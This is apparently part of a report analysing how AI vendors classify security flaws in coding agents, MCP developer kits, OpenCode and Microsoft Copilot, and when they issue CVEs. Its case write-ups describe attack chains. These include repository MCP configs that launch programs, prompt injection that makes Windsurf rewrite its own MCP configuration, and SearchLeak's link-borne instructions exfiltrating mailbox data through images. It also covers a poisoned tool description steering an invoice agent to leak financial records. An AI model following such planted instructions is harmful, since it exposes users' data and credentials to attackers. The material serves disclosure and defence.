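Anthropic did not decline Novee's Claude Code findings. Coverage that week, including the headline of 송's article, caused some confusion by linking them to a reply in which Anthropic called a behaviour "working as designed". Anthropic sent that reply to Immersive Labs, whose researcher Kevin Breen had reported a separate problem.

Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) describes a developer who has told Claude Code to trust a repository. The developer later switches to a stranger's proposed changes to review them and opens Claude Code. If the stranger has added a file listing a local MCP server, Claude Code starts that server before the developer types anything. The server can be any program, including one that steals credentials.

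Anthropic replied that trusting a folder covers its configuration and anything the developer later brings into it, including other branches, so running the new configuration "does not cross a security boundary". It compared this to Microsoft's VS Code editor, which also does not prompt the developer again when the folder's contents change.

Immersive conceded that this was consistent with Anthropic's threat model but argued that the threat model was wrong. It said that trusting a repository is different from trusting every change that anyone proposes to it. It suggested that Claude Code record a fingerprint of each configuration file and ask the user again if one changes. Immersive admitted that some people would click through the new prompt, but the prompt would at least appear when the danger arose.

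Anthropic has the better argument if the question is whether Claude Code broke its stated rule. Its argument is weaker if implicit policies count. Developers normally review a stranger's code to find out whether it is safe, so they have good reason to expect that it will not run before they accept it.

### Who configured the secrets

The vendors' strongest argument is that the repository's owner chooses which secrets a workflow holds, which events start it and what the agent may do. By default, GitHub Actions withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks, as Guan acknowledged. If an owner overrides that protection, the resulting exposure tends not to count as a vulnerability under the CVE rules, provided the risk was well documented.

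That defence fits part of Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review, but it fits the Gemini attack less well because that attack began with a GitHub issue. Anthropic added its security considerations after Guan's report, so anyone who had already installed the tool could not have read them first.

RyotaK's finding exposes a different weakness in the defence, because an owner who had limited the tool to trusted people could still have received requests from a stranger's bot. According to trackr.live, RyotaK also found example workflows that let anyone start the agent. An owner who copied one technically chose that setting, but was following the vendor's example.

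Novee's tests make it even harder to blame customers, because the vendors had configured the repositories themselves. If Anthropic's and Google's own engineers left secrets accessible, it is hard to call an ordinary project careless for doing the same. This argument is weaker for OpenAI, because its problem arose from a particular sequence of runs that many customers would never set up.

### Users who stay on an old version

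Even if owners are responsible for the configuration, they need to know when something is wrong with it. The Next Web criticised the three companies for leaving users of older versions unaware of the risk. Many owners pin a GitHub action to an exact version so that nobody can change it without their knowledge. Pinning is sensible security practice, but it also prevents them from automatically receiving a fix that was never announced. Without a CVE, scanners will not flag the old version either.

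The lack of an advisory matters more for Anthropic's and Google's actions than for Copilot's agent, which GitHub runs for customers. The fixes to the two actions were partial, and the most useful thing an owner could do was restrict the agent's tools. Owners could have learned that from an advisory whether or not they updated.

After Guan published the method in April, a vendor could no longer reasonably delay an advisory to avoid helping attackers while it worked on a fix.

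Updating is also not enough after a credential theft, because a stolen key works until its owner replaces it. In the Claude Code attack, the key could leak through a log that few people check, so a project could install the corrected version and remain exposed. A later flaw that Guan found in Claude Code's network sandbox let programs reach sites outside the user's permitted list from October 2025 until version 2.1.90 in April 2026, according to SecurityWeek. Users who relied on that list would need those dates to know which months of activity to check and which keys to replace. Anthropic marked Guan's report as a duplicate.

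## Code execution through MCP: the OX Security and OpenCode reports

Most of the attacks so far needed a model to follow planted text, so a vendor could point to prompt injection, which nobody has solved. Two reports from 2026 concerned more ordinary software. In April, OX Security reported that MCP's official developer kits run whatever command an application gives them. Anthropic declined to change the kits. In October, Pillar Security reported that a malicious server could run programs on a developer's computer while the developer signed in to it through OpenCode, a popular coding agent. OpenCode's makers fixed the flaw but did not accept that it was a vulnerability.

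### How a configuration entry becomes a command

A host reaches a remote MCP server over the web, but it starts a local server itself, as a program on the same computer. It then exchanges text with the local server through the program's standard input and output, a method called stdio. For a stdio server, the host's configuration must contain the command that starts the program.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the developer kit runs the command before checking for a working MCP server. If the kit finds no server, it returns an error, but a command to delete files, for example, would already have deleted them. OX found the same behaviour in the kits for every programming language it examined.

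Running the command is harmless if the application's developer wrote it. It becomes dangerous if the application builds the command from text that an outsider can supply, because the outsider can then run any command without needing an MCP server. Advice to connect only to trustworthy servers doesn't prevent this, because the attack doesn't require a connection to one.

### OX's four kinds of attack

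OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* groups the affected products by how the attacker's command gets into the configuration.

| Route | What the attacker does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Settings page | Adds an "MCP server" with a command of their choice | GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720), LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224) |
| Settings page with a filter | Picks a permitted program that can start other programs | Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625), Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) |
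| Prompt injection | Plants text that makes a coding tool edit its own MCP configuration | Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) |
| Hidden option | Sends a stdio configuration that the settings page does not offer | DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015), Letta (no CVE) |

Only the prompt-injection route depends on a model's mistake. In its announcement of the research, OX replaces the hidden option with a different fourth route, in which it got a malicious test server into nine of eleven MCP directories. The third-party server argument fits well only for this attack, because the victim would have to choose and install the server.

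A CVE number can make some of the settings-page cases look more clear-cut than they are. LiteLLM's flaw requires the attacker to be logged in, and a vendor could argue that anyone allowed to add a local server is supposed to be able to run programs, but LiteLLM still fixed it. Bisheng would have had trouble making that argument because it let anyone register for an account.

LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications that IBM owns, took longer to get a CVE. OX reported its attack on 11 January 2026, and LangFlow's maintainers did not directly acknowledge the report until 18 March. The attack began with a feature that gave any visitor a login token. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes an October bulletin in which IBM assigned CVE-2026-93680 to this automatic login and CVE-2026-110186 to a related way of running code through MCP. The corrected version, 1.13.0, turns automatic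 login off by default. Because the flaw was in who counted as authorised, IBM could still let authorised users run code.

### The estimate of 200,000 servers

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total". According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, OX extrapolated the larger number from the 7,000 servers it found.

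Some extrapolation is reasonable because an internet scan misses servers on private networks, although an attacker on the internet usually can't see them either. A server that uses stdio is also safe from these attacks if its developer fixed the command in advance. The number of installations therefore doesn't show how many servers an outsider could take over.

The best-supported figure is smaller, at 915 publicly accessible LangFlow installations. OX found these and had an attack on LangFlow that required no account. It also ran commands on six live platforms with real users, which is good evidence that developers make this mistake in practice.

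Opinions of the research differed. VentureBeat quotes Kevin Curran, a cybersecurity professor at Ulster University, who saw "a shocking gap in the security of foundational AI infrastructure". Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, called the work worth reading but thought its headline overstated the technical finding. Smimite's view is closer to the evidence, because OX showed that a number of applications contained a serious error and that a developer kit did little to discourage it.

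### Anthropic's "expected" reply

OX raised the issue several times, starting in November 2025, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026). Anthropic answered that the behaviour was "expected" and declined to change the protocol. It did not object to OX publishing.

According to OX, Anthropic also said that stdio's way of running commands was a secure default and that developers were responsible for checking their inputs. VentureBeat points out that "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on the record. Anthropic did not respond to VentureBeat's request for comment, so the fuller argument comes from OX, which disagreed with it.

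The argument is still good, because starting a program is the whole purpose of stdio. Most programming languages have a function that runs any command, and when an application passes a stranger's text to that function, security researchers blame the application. The applications received CVEs and MCP did not, which is consistent with the CVE rule on shared specifications because an application can use stdio securely by fixing the command in advance.

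OX's better point was about warnings. A programmer who calls a function for running commands knows what it does, whereas one who fills in the settings for an MCP server may not realise that the settings can run anything. OX proposed two changes to the kit:

- developers would list the permitted commands in advance, and users would choose from the list;
- or developers would have to set an option, with "unsafe" in its name, before the kit accepted arbitrary commands.

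The second change would have taken little work and made developers aware of the danger, though it would not have blocked any attack by itself. The first would block more, but OX exaggerated when it wrote that one change to the kits would protect every project built on them. Flowise already had a list of permitted programs, and OX got past it in one step. A list of permitted complete commands would be stricter, but an application like Claude Desktop has to start servers that its developers have never heard of.

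The kit can warrant a CVE even when developers are responsible for their own code. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reports that on 20 October the MCP project published five advisories for its official TypeScript kit. Three of the flaws require developers to change their own code or settings as well as install the update. One of those three let a server accept access tokens issued for a different service. None of the five affects servers that only use stdio. The project evidently considers a missing check in the kit a flaw even when developers have to complete the fix, so Anthropic's position on stdio has to rest on the claim that the kit did what it was instructed to do.

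### The other rejections

OX Security names thirteen products whose makers treated its findings as expected behaviour, including MCP, LangChain's connector for MCP, an NVIDIA toolkit, an Amazon project, Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. OX lists three reasons vendors gave, but does not match them to particular products.

One answer was that the product exists to let users run code. That is a good answer if the user owns the computer, but not if the product lets strangers act as users. Another was that the product only passes messages along and the developers who build on it must secure their own applications. This is Anthropic's argument applied one level down. The last was that the code runs in a sandbox and can't reach other people's data. OX accepted this but replied that an attacker could still use the sandbox for free computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency.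 A vendor might well want to stop that, but it isn't a data leak, and a working sandbox is the best of the three answers to a report about stolen data.

Upsonic added a warning about running arbitrary commands, and OX's list of CVEs gives its status as "Warning" where others have "Patched". A flaw can therefore have a CVE and be a documented risk at the same time.

### Why user approval separated Windsurf from the rest

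Windsurf was the only coding tool to receive a CVE from this research. In the attack OX describes, a developer visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks harmless. When Windsurf requests the site, it receives different content, which includes a malicious instruction. Windsurf then edits its MCP configuration without showing the developer the change, and the new entry's command runs immediately.

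OX Security found the same weakness in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but each of those tools asked for the user's permission at least once before changing the file. By the vendors' standards, the change was therefore the user's decision and the behaviour was not a vulnerability. OX objected that users could approve the change without knowing what the new configuration contained or what it was for.

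The distinction makes sense if the tool displays the command and the user accepts it, because the user then had a control and chose to let the command through. If the tool only asks permission to edit a file, the user approves the edit without knowing that a program will run. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they are "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval", which assumes that the product shows them what they need to review. OX discusses the four tools as a group and does not describe what each one displayed, so we can't tell from its report whether all four approvals were meaningful.

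In *Envade*, a report from Oasis Security, Luz (2026) examined the window that Microsoft's VS Code editor displays before it installs an MCP server. The window showed five fields, but the editor installed ten. An attacker could write a link that used a hidden field to run code after one click. The user had approved the installation, but could not reasonably be said to have approved the hidden part.

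The Windsurf attack also needed some help from the user. OX calls it "zero-click", but it starts with someone copying a prompt from an attacker's website. The official severity score of 8.0, which comes from a CISA programme and is reproduced in GCVE (2026), is also based on no user action. Counting the copied prompt would lower the score to 7.3. However, the 8.0 score is also based on only a small loss of confidentiality, which seems too low for an attack that can run any program. Changing both inputs gives 7.8, which is still below the "Critical" rating that OX used.

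MITRE, which can assign CVEs for products that no other CNA covers, assigned this one on 15 April, not Windsurf's makers, and cited only OX's advisory. The vendor and product fields contain "n/a", and Windsurf appears only in the description. NVD's *CVE-2026-30615 Detail* (2026) has no severity assessment of its own. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026), a copy of the record that includes changes up to 27 April, lists no fix or workaround from the vendor. The CVE shows that MITRE found OX's description sufficient, but it isn't evidence of what Windsurf's makers thought.

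### OpenCode's sign-in flaw

The OpenCode case involves both a malicious third-party server and a conventional coding error. The coding error makes it a harder test of the argument that users are responsible for the servers they connect.

Many remote MCP servers require the user to sign in. The server sends the coding agent the address of a sign-in page, which the agent opens in the user's browser. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In on Windows* (2026) explains that OpenCode passed this address to a helper package, which pasted it into a command for PowerShell, a Windows program that runs typed commands. The helper did not escape the address, so a malicious server could include its own command in the address, and the attack did not require a model to misread anything. Koi Security had found the same type of error in Anthropic's Chrome extension.

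The flaw affected versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 on Windows, including the Linux environment that runs inside Windows. To exploit it, an attacker had to control a server the developer had already added, and the developer had to start the sign-in. The server could have been legitimate when the developer added it, since an attacker can take over a server or acquire its web address later.

Pillar reported the flaw privately on 29 August 2026. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed it on 28 September in version 1.18.33, and Pillar published its findings on 19 October. Anomaly did not request a CVE or publish an advisory.

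Pillar proposed a severity of 9.8 out of 10. That seems too high, because in the version of the scale that most CVE records use, a flaw that requires user action can score at most 9.6. If the sign-in counts as user action and the other assumptions stay the same, the score is 8.8.

### What it means to trust a server

Anomaly told Pillar that a malicious MCP server was outside its threat model. OpenCode's security policy already said that "external MCP servers you configure are outside our trust boundary". Anomaly can't inspect every server its users might add, and a hostile server can mislead the model or keep the data it receives even when OpenCode works correctly.

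The policy makes the most sense for local servers. These usually run with the developer's own privileges, so a malicious one can steal files without exploiting a flaw in OpenCode.

This flaw let a remote server run commands on the developer's machine, which it normally can't do. The CVE rules list such an increase in an attacker's access as a security impact. A browser maker would not dismiss a flaw that let websites run programs on people's computers just because people choose which websites to visit. A developer who adds a remote server has agreed to send it requests and read its answers, which doesn't seem to include letting it run PowerShell commands.

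Makers of similar software have classified this kind of flaw differently from Anomaly. In July 2025, a nearly identical error in mcp-remote, a program that links local hosts to remote servers, received CVE-2025-6514. GitLab's *mcp-remote exposed to OS command injection via untrusted MCP server connections* describes it as a danger of connecting to untrusted servers, so the flaw received a CVE even though an attack requires a malicious server. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58062* (2025) records another such flaw, from August 2025, in an MCP extension for VS Code. It also affected Windows users who connected to an attacker's server, and it received a severity score of 7.3.

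Anomaly has also published advisories for other ways of running code through OpenCode. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026) describes a version that started a web server with no password on the developer's computer. Any website could use that server to run commands. *Discovering and exploiting a remote code execution vulnerability in OpenCode (GHSA-632h-h47v-g4x4)* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) describes a later flaw that let a malicious web page make OpenCode install an attacker's package as an upgrade.

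The upgrade flaw received an advisory even though it was in an optional server mode that the policy also appears to exclude. The policy says of that mode that "any functionality it provides is not a vulnerability". One difference is that the web page belonged to a stranger, whereas the developer had added the MCP server. If that explains the decision, Anomaly was classifying flaws more by who the attacker was than by what its own code allowed them to do.

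### Whether a fix is an admission

Pillar's side can point out that Anomaly changed the code a month after the private report, and that the change closed the hole. Anomaly also added a check that the address was an ordinary web address. This would not have stopped Pillar's attack, which used an ordinary web address, but it is a standard defence against malicious sign-in addresses. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* had found that VS Code and Windsurf could open a file if a server supplied the file's location instead of a web address. Anomaly was evidently trying to limit what a malicious server could do, even though its policy placed such servers outside its boundary.

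Anomaly could fairly answer that a vendor can improve its software without admitting that the old version was defective. Developers often add protection against attacks they never promised to stop. If every such change counted as an admission, cautious vendors would have a reason not to make these changes. The fix here was also an update to a third-party package, and projects update dependencies for many reasons.

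The CVE rules give weight to a supplier's own determination that its product has a vulnerability, but they do not treat a code change as such a determination, and Anomaly had stated that OpenCode did not have a vulnerability. The fix does show that Anomaly could block the attack and still let people use MCP servers, which makes it difficult to describe the danger as an unavoidable part of connecting them. Whether there was a vulnerability depends on how the old version behaved, and it let a remote server run commands on the developer's computer. On that evidence, OpenCode had a vulnerability of its own, regardless of the fix.

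Likewise, the fact that Anthropic changed nothing after OX's report doesn't show that its developer kit was sound. The reason to accept Anthropic's classification is that developers can use the kit securely. By contrast, OpenCode's users on Windows could protect themselves from a malicious server only by not signing in to it.

### Fixing without notice

Anomaly described the change as a reorganisation of the code that opens the browser. Neither that description nor the release notes mentioned a security flaw, so users who read them would have had no particular reason to install version 1.18.33 quickly.

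In *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, Poireault (2026) reports Pillar's complaint that vulnerability scanners and automatic alerts would not identify the affected installations. To find them, a company has to check the version of OpenCode on each computer. Anthropic and Google had left users in a similar position when they partially fixed their GitHub tools without publishing an advisory.

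A vendor has a good reason to delay an advisory for a while, because it tells attackers where to look and users need time to update. That reason is weaker for open-source software, because anyone can read the changed code. In the three weeks between the fix and Pillar's publication, a skilled attacker could have found the flaw by comparing the two versions, while most users did not know it existed. The reason no longer applied once Pillar published, as was already the case after Guan published in April.

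Anomaly could have warned users without changing its position. It could have published an advisory stating that a malicious server could run code on Windows, that Anomaly considered such servers outside its threat model, and that users should update anyway.

In 2023, someone reported the helper package's behaviour on Windows as a command-injection risk. Version 11 of the package fixed it, but Anomaly was still using an older release in OpenCode.

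## Microsoft Copilot: CVEs for some leaks, guidance for others

In early 2025, the security company Aim Security found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, pull sensitive data out of internal files (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft assigned this leak, known as EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 in June. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the CVE has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, which makes it an early CVE for an assistant that customers could not patch themselves.

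Microsoft announced a security flaw in a service where users had nothing to install, whereas Anomaly had fixed software on its users' computers without announcing one. Microsoft has since issued CVEs for several more Copilot leaks. But it has also closed reports without a CVE, and in June 2026 it responded to one kind of MCP attack by advising customers.

### SearchLeak's three weaknesses

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), a security company's report published on 15 June, describes an attack on Copilot's Enterprise Search, which looks through a company's email, meetings and files. The victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot then searches the victim's mailbox and sends what it finds to the attacker. The attack combined three weaknesses:

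- **The search link.** A link to Copilot's search page can include the text of a search. Copilot treated that text as instructions and followed them as soon as the page opened, so whoever wrote the link could direct the assistant.
- **The late safeguard.** The attacker's instructions made Copilot put an image in its answer, with the stolen text inside the image's web address. Microsoft had a safeguard that made such images harmless, but it ran only when the answer was complete. The victim's browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, and requested the image first.
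- **Bing's image search.** The page allowed images only from approved sites, which should have blocked the request. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was on the approved list, and its image search fetches any address a visitor gives it. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's site.

Bing played the same part here as Slack's link previews did in the leak from Anthropic's Slack server.

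Varonis wrote that the attack needed all three weaknesses, so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing any one of them. Only the search link involves a language model. The other two are older kinds of web flaw that Microsoft could fix without making Copilot better at recognising malicious instructions. Varonis had already used the search-link method against consumer Copilot, in an attack called Reprompt, and was surprised that it still worked in the enterprise product.

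Customers could do little about this. They could train staff to look carefully at links, but the link led to a real Microsoft site. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain Turns the AI Assistant Into a Data Theft Partner* concluded that the fix was almost entirely up to the developer.

### What the CVE record describes

Microsoft published CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis's report. Microsoft's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw Critical. Microsoft had already "fully mitigated" it, and users did not need to take any action. Microsoft said it published the CVE "to provide further transparency".

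The record describes only one weakness, command injection, which corresponds most closely to the search link. It doesn't mention the late safeguard or Bing. Even for the search link, the description fits loosely, because the instructions in a SearchLeak link were mostly ordinary English, unlike those in the attack on Anthropic's Chrome extension. Copilot would have followed them with or without special characters. A better remedy would be for Copilot to wait until the user submits the search, which is how Anthropic fixed a similar link in Claude Desktop.

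Microsoft can defend issuing one CVE for the whole chain, because the CVE rules count interdependent conditions as a single vulnerability. It could also have defended issuing more than one, since the weaknesses had separate fixes and Bing is a separate product. With a single record, however, customers cannot learn which of the three weaknesses Microsoft fixed. If Bing still fetches any address it receives, an attacker could exploit that behavior again through another flaw in Copilot.

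Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 6.5, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026). The change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that the database's score is higher because it was calculated as if the victim did not have to do anything. Microsoft's score is more accurate because the victim has to click the link.

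### Microsoft's severity table for AI

A score of 6.5 is only "medium" on the CVSS scale. The Critical rating comes from Microsoft's own system, which it extended in August 2023 to cover flaws specific to AI. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) presented the change as a way to clarify how the company assesses reports. These are the parts of the current classification that matter most for data leaks:

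| What the attacker can do | What the victim has to do | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Use prompt injection to take another user's data, or to perform privileged actions as that user | Nothing | Critical |
| The same | Click at least once | Important |
| Extract other users' confidential inputs to the model | Not specified | Important |
| Extract the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model | Not specified | Not a vulnerability |

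In this classification, Microsoft treats prompt injection as a type of vulnerability and grades it by its consequences. Its example is a model that wrongly prioritises text from an untrusted source over its system prompt. That is a mistake by the model, not a coding error, so the classification is closer to the idea of a "model vulnerability" than Microsoft's CVE records are. Those records list Copilot products as affected and describe the flaws in ordinary software terms.

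By this table, SearchLeak should have been rated Important because it needed a click. Microsoft uses the table as a guideline and also considers how easy an attack is. That may explain the higher rating, since people are likely to click a link to a site they trust.

The table has no exception for instructions that arrive through a third-party tool. If the Larkfield clerk had been using Copilot, the invoice comment would have let an attacker take another user's data, which rates at least Important. Microsoft's bounty terms contain the exceptions that a vendor might use against such a report.

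### More CVEs for hosted Copilot products

Microsoft published three other Copilot CVEs on 7 May 2026. Two affected Business Chat in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the third affected Copilot Chat in the Edge browser. Microsoft rated all three Critical, scored each 7.5, and said customers did not need to act.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* for CVE-2026-26129, the first of the Business Chat advisories, credits only Estevam Arantes, a Microsoft employee. Microsoft could have fixed the flaw on its own servers without outsiders knowing, so its decision to publish a CVE suggests that these disclosures are not just a response to researchers who are about to go public. Microsoft's advisory of the same title for CVE-2026-26164 credits Arantes and a researcher called 0xSombra, and Microsoft (2026) credits Spandan Pokhrel for CVE-2026-33111, the flaw in Edge.

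The three advisories reveal little about how Microsoft classifies prompt injection, because none of them describes how the attack worked. They put the flaws in three different categories, all for improper handling of special characters or injected text. Microsoft changed the description of one flaw to "command injection" on 1 June, according to *CVE-2026-26129* (2026). Neither these advisories nor the SearchLeak advisory uses CWE-1427, the category specific to language models, so a search by that category would miss all four.

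In August, Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-24301 to CoSnitch, Varonis's name for a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot. The attack alone could reach only what the victim had shared with Copilot during their sessions. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that if the victim had connected apps such as Gmail or Google Drive, Copilot could also send out passwords from emails and information from stored files.

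Microsoft recorded the flaw as Copilot's even though the victim had chosen to connect Gmail, which Google runs. Connecting an outside service therefore did not by itself make the user responsible for the leak. But this case is easier to classify than Larkfield's because Gmail supplied only the stolen data, not the malicious instructions.

### John Russell's closed reports

Microsoft took a different view of four issues that security engineer John Russell reported in Copilot. According to the technology company TecnetOne, Russell showed that direct and indirect prompt injection could expose the system prompt. He also bypassed a file-type restriction by converting a file to plain text and having Copilot rebuild it, and ran commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

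Microsoft compared the reports with its published criteria and closed them. Russell had made Copilot do things it was not supposed to do, but Microsoft said that the behaviour affected only his own session and did not cross a defined security boundary. Nobody had gained unauthorised access to data or extra privileges.

That reasoning works well for the system prompt, which the severity table explicitly excludes. TecnetOne adds that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, does not consider an exposed system prompt a vulnerability in itself. Exposure becomes a risk if the prompt contains secrets or the product relies on it to enforce security. Running commands in an isolated environment is also harmless to others as long as the isolation holds.

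The upload restriction is a harder case. If it exists to protect users from files they open by mistake, a user who deliberately evades it harms nobody else. But an employer might rely on it to control which files its staff can give to Copilot. The restriction would then be meant to stop the user who evades it, and "only the user's own session" would be a weaker answer.

Russell objected that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, and concluded that the problem was poor validation by Microsoft, not an inherent limit of language models. The comparison is evidence that Microsoft could have blocked these inputs, but it does not address Microsoft's main point that accepting them gave an attacker nothing belonging to anyone else. The CVE rules support Microsoft, because a condition with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, however easy it would be to fix.

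Microsoft's test is less clear when one person's text affects another's session. TecnetOne mentions a Word document whose hidden instructions made Copilot behave erratically and crash. No data leaked, but the person who wrote the document could disrupt the work of whoever opened it. Microsoft's bounty terms exclude attacks that only deny someone a service, so a report of this one would probably earn nothing, even though the attack affects someone else.

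Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a separate report about GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers. The security company contacted GitHub in July 2025 but could not use the reporting site GitHub required. It sent the report to Microsoft in August, after the project's instructions began directing researchers there. Microsoft replied that the attack was not a security issue because "Workspace Trust", a feature that asks programmers whether they trust a folder, should mitigate it. Anthropic gave Immersive Labs much the same answer about Claude Code. The objection to both answers is that a programmer who trusts a project may not expect its file names to act as instructions.

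### What the bounty terms exclude

Microsoft has published separate bounty terms for its two main Copilot products. From 17 February to 18 March 2026, it offered bounties for Microsoft 365 Copilot to researchers in a live hacking event. The standing *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version. Both programmes offered between $250 and $30,000, and both list issues that typically earn nothing.

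| Exclusion | Microsoft 365 Copilot event | Consumer programme |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection with no security impact on anyone but the attacker | Yes | Yes |
| Patterns or categories for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations" | Yes | Yes |
| A user-created agent with "an insecure design or implementation" | Yes | Not listed |
| Flaws that Microsoft addresses only by updating its documentation | Yes | Not listed |
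| Flaws based on third parties | Yes | Only if they have no qualifying impact on Copilot |
| Flaws in OpenAI's model | Not listed | Yes; researchers should report them to OpenAI |

The exclusion for attacks that affect only the attacker is the same test Microsoft applied to Russell. The exclusion for broad mitigations is much less predictable because neither set of terms names the patterns under investigation. Prompt injection could be one, since every AI company is looking for a general defence. A researcher might find a leak that exposes other people's email and learn only afterwards that Microsoft considers it part of a known problem.

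The exclusion for user-created agents covers only agents that their creators designed or built insecurely, so a flaw in Microsoft's platform that affects every agent could still qualify. But a platform flaw is hard to tell apart from an insecure design when that design consists of connecting a tool that the platform offers. A separate exclusion for "user-created content or applications" gives Microsoft another reason to refuse.

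The documentation exclusion covers "vulnerabilities that are addressed via product documentation updates", so Microsoft accepts that something can be a vulnerability even if Microsoft responds only by changing the documentation. A researcher who receives no money under this exclusion could quote it to argue for a CVE.

The label also affects the bounty. At the hacking event, Microsoft offered up to $20,000 for a critical command injection flaw, but only up to $8,000 for a critical flaw in "inference manipulation", the category that contains prompt injection. A report that fits several categories earns the highest single award. Researchers therefore have a financial reason to look for a conventional error somewhere in the chain and to describe the leak in those terms.

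### The poisoned tool in a Copilot Studio agent

On 30 June 2026 Microsoft's incident-response team described an attack that closely resembles the Larkfield leak. In the hypothetical scenario (Microsoft, 2026), a finance department builds an invoice-handling agent with Copilot Studio, a product for making custom agents. The agent connects to a list of approved suppliers, to Outlook email and to a third-party MCP server that checks bank details. The manager responsible for the service approves the server, but nobody does a separate security review.

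A developer then carries out a tool poisoning attack by adding hidden instructions to the third-party tool's description. The instructions are to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and include a summary of them in the next request. The tool's displayed name and summary stay the same, and the changed description takes effect at once unless the configuration requires a new approval. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice data to the server along with the legitimate request. The server returns a plausible answer and passes the data to the attacker.

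The Hacker News (2026) notes that Microsoft built the example to show a pattern and reported no named victim. But Microsoft says such techniques have been observed against a growing range of business agents in 2026.

Microsoft's post treats the attack as a matter for customer guidance and not as a product flaw. It says the pattern "does not exploit a vulnerability in Copilot itself" and locates the problem in a trust boundary that outside tools introduce. It announces no CVE and no change to Copilot Studio. Instead, it asks the customer to do the following:

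- keep a list of approved MCP publishers and servers, each third-party server with a named owner;
- turn off "Allow all" for MCP connections and enable only the tools an agent needs;
- review changes to a tool's description as carefully as changes to the agent's own instructions;
- require a person's approval for sensitive actions, such as reading financial data or sharing it outside the company;
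- use Microsoft's security products to inspect descriptions, block confidential data in outgoing requests and raise alerts.

This advice is sensible, and some of it depends on knowledge that only the customer has, such as which supplier a finance department has good reason to trust. Requiring human approval before the agent shared the data would also have given the analyst a chance to stop the leak, if the approval request showed what the agent was about to send.

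Microsoft could carry out other parts of the advice for everyone. It runs the platform that loads the description, so it could suspend a tool when its description changes, until someone approves it again. The post says that re-approval depends on the configuration but does not give Copilot Studio's default setting. It also warns that "no alert may fire in default configurations". If an agent with default settings accepts a changed description without asking, the CVE rules on exploitable defaults would favour treating that as a vulnerability in Copilot Studio, unless Microsoft had documented the behaviour consistently and it was widely known.

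Microsoft also argues that the vulnerability "is not in any single system". It says every action was legitimate because the customer had approved the tool and the agent used the analyst's own permissions. But each action in SearchLeak also used the victim's own permissions, and Microsoft still issued a CVE.

A leak from Copilot Studio had received a CVE six months earlier. Claw Times reports that Capsule Security found a way to attack customers' agents through forms in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Microsoft patched the flaw, called ShareLeak, on 15 January 2026. MITRE's record, *CVE-2026-21520*, lists Copilot Studio as the product and classifies the flaw as command injection. So Microsoft does not exempt an agent from the CVE system merely because a customer built it.

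The comparison is inexact because the June post gave advice about a general pattern. Microsoft had received no report of a specific agent leaking data on default settings, so it had not refused to assign a CVE for such a leak.

### What separates the CVEs from the guidance

Microsoft's choice between a CVE and guidance could depend on whether an attacker can reach another person's data, whether Microsoft runs the component that failed, or whether a discrete fix exists. Each explanation fits some cases better than others.

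| Case | Another person's data at risk | Microsoft runs the component | Discrete fix | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak | Yes | Yes | Yes | CVE |
| CoSnitch | Yes | Yes | Yes | CVE |
| ShareLeak | Yes | Yes, though customers build the agents | Incomplete, according to Capsule | CVE |
| Russell's reports | No, by Microsoft's account | Yes | Probably, since Claude refused the inputs | Closed |
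| Poisoned invoice tool | Yes | The agent platform, but not the tool | None announced | Guidance |

Whether a leak has a discrete fix is the weakest explanation for which leaks receive CVEs. The leaks Russell reported probably had one but received no CVE, while ShareLeak received a CVE even though Capsule found that data could still get out after the patch. Fixes for this kind of leak also tend to block one extraction method at a time. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (December 2026) described three new ways for a malicious email to extract data, more than a year after EchoLeak. They used an image address, a link to a saved file, and code, and Microsoft released fixes on three separate dates between September and November.

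Microsoft states in both its severity table and its bounty terms that it considers whether an attack crosses from one user to another. This test explains Microsoft's handling of Russell's reports well, but it cannot explain its handling of the poisoned invoice tool, which exposes a company's financial records to an outsider.

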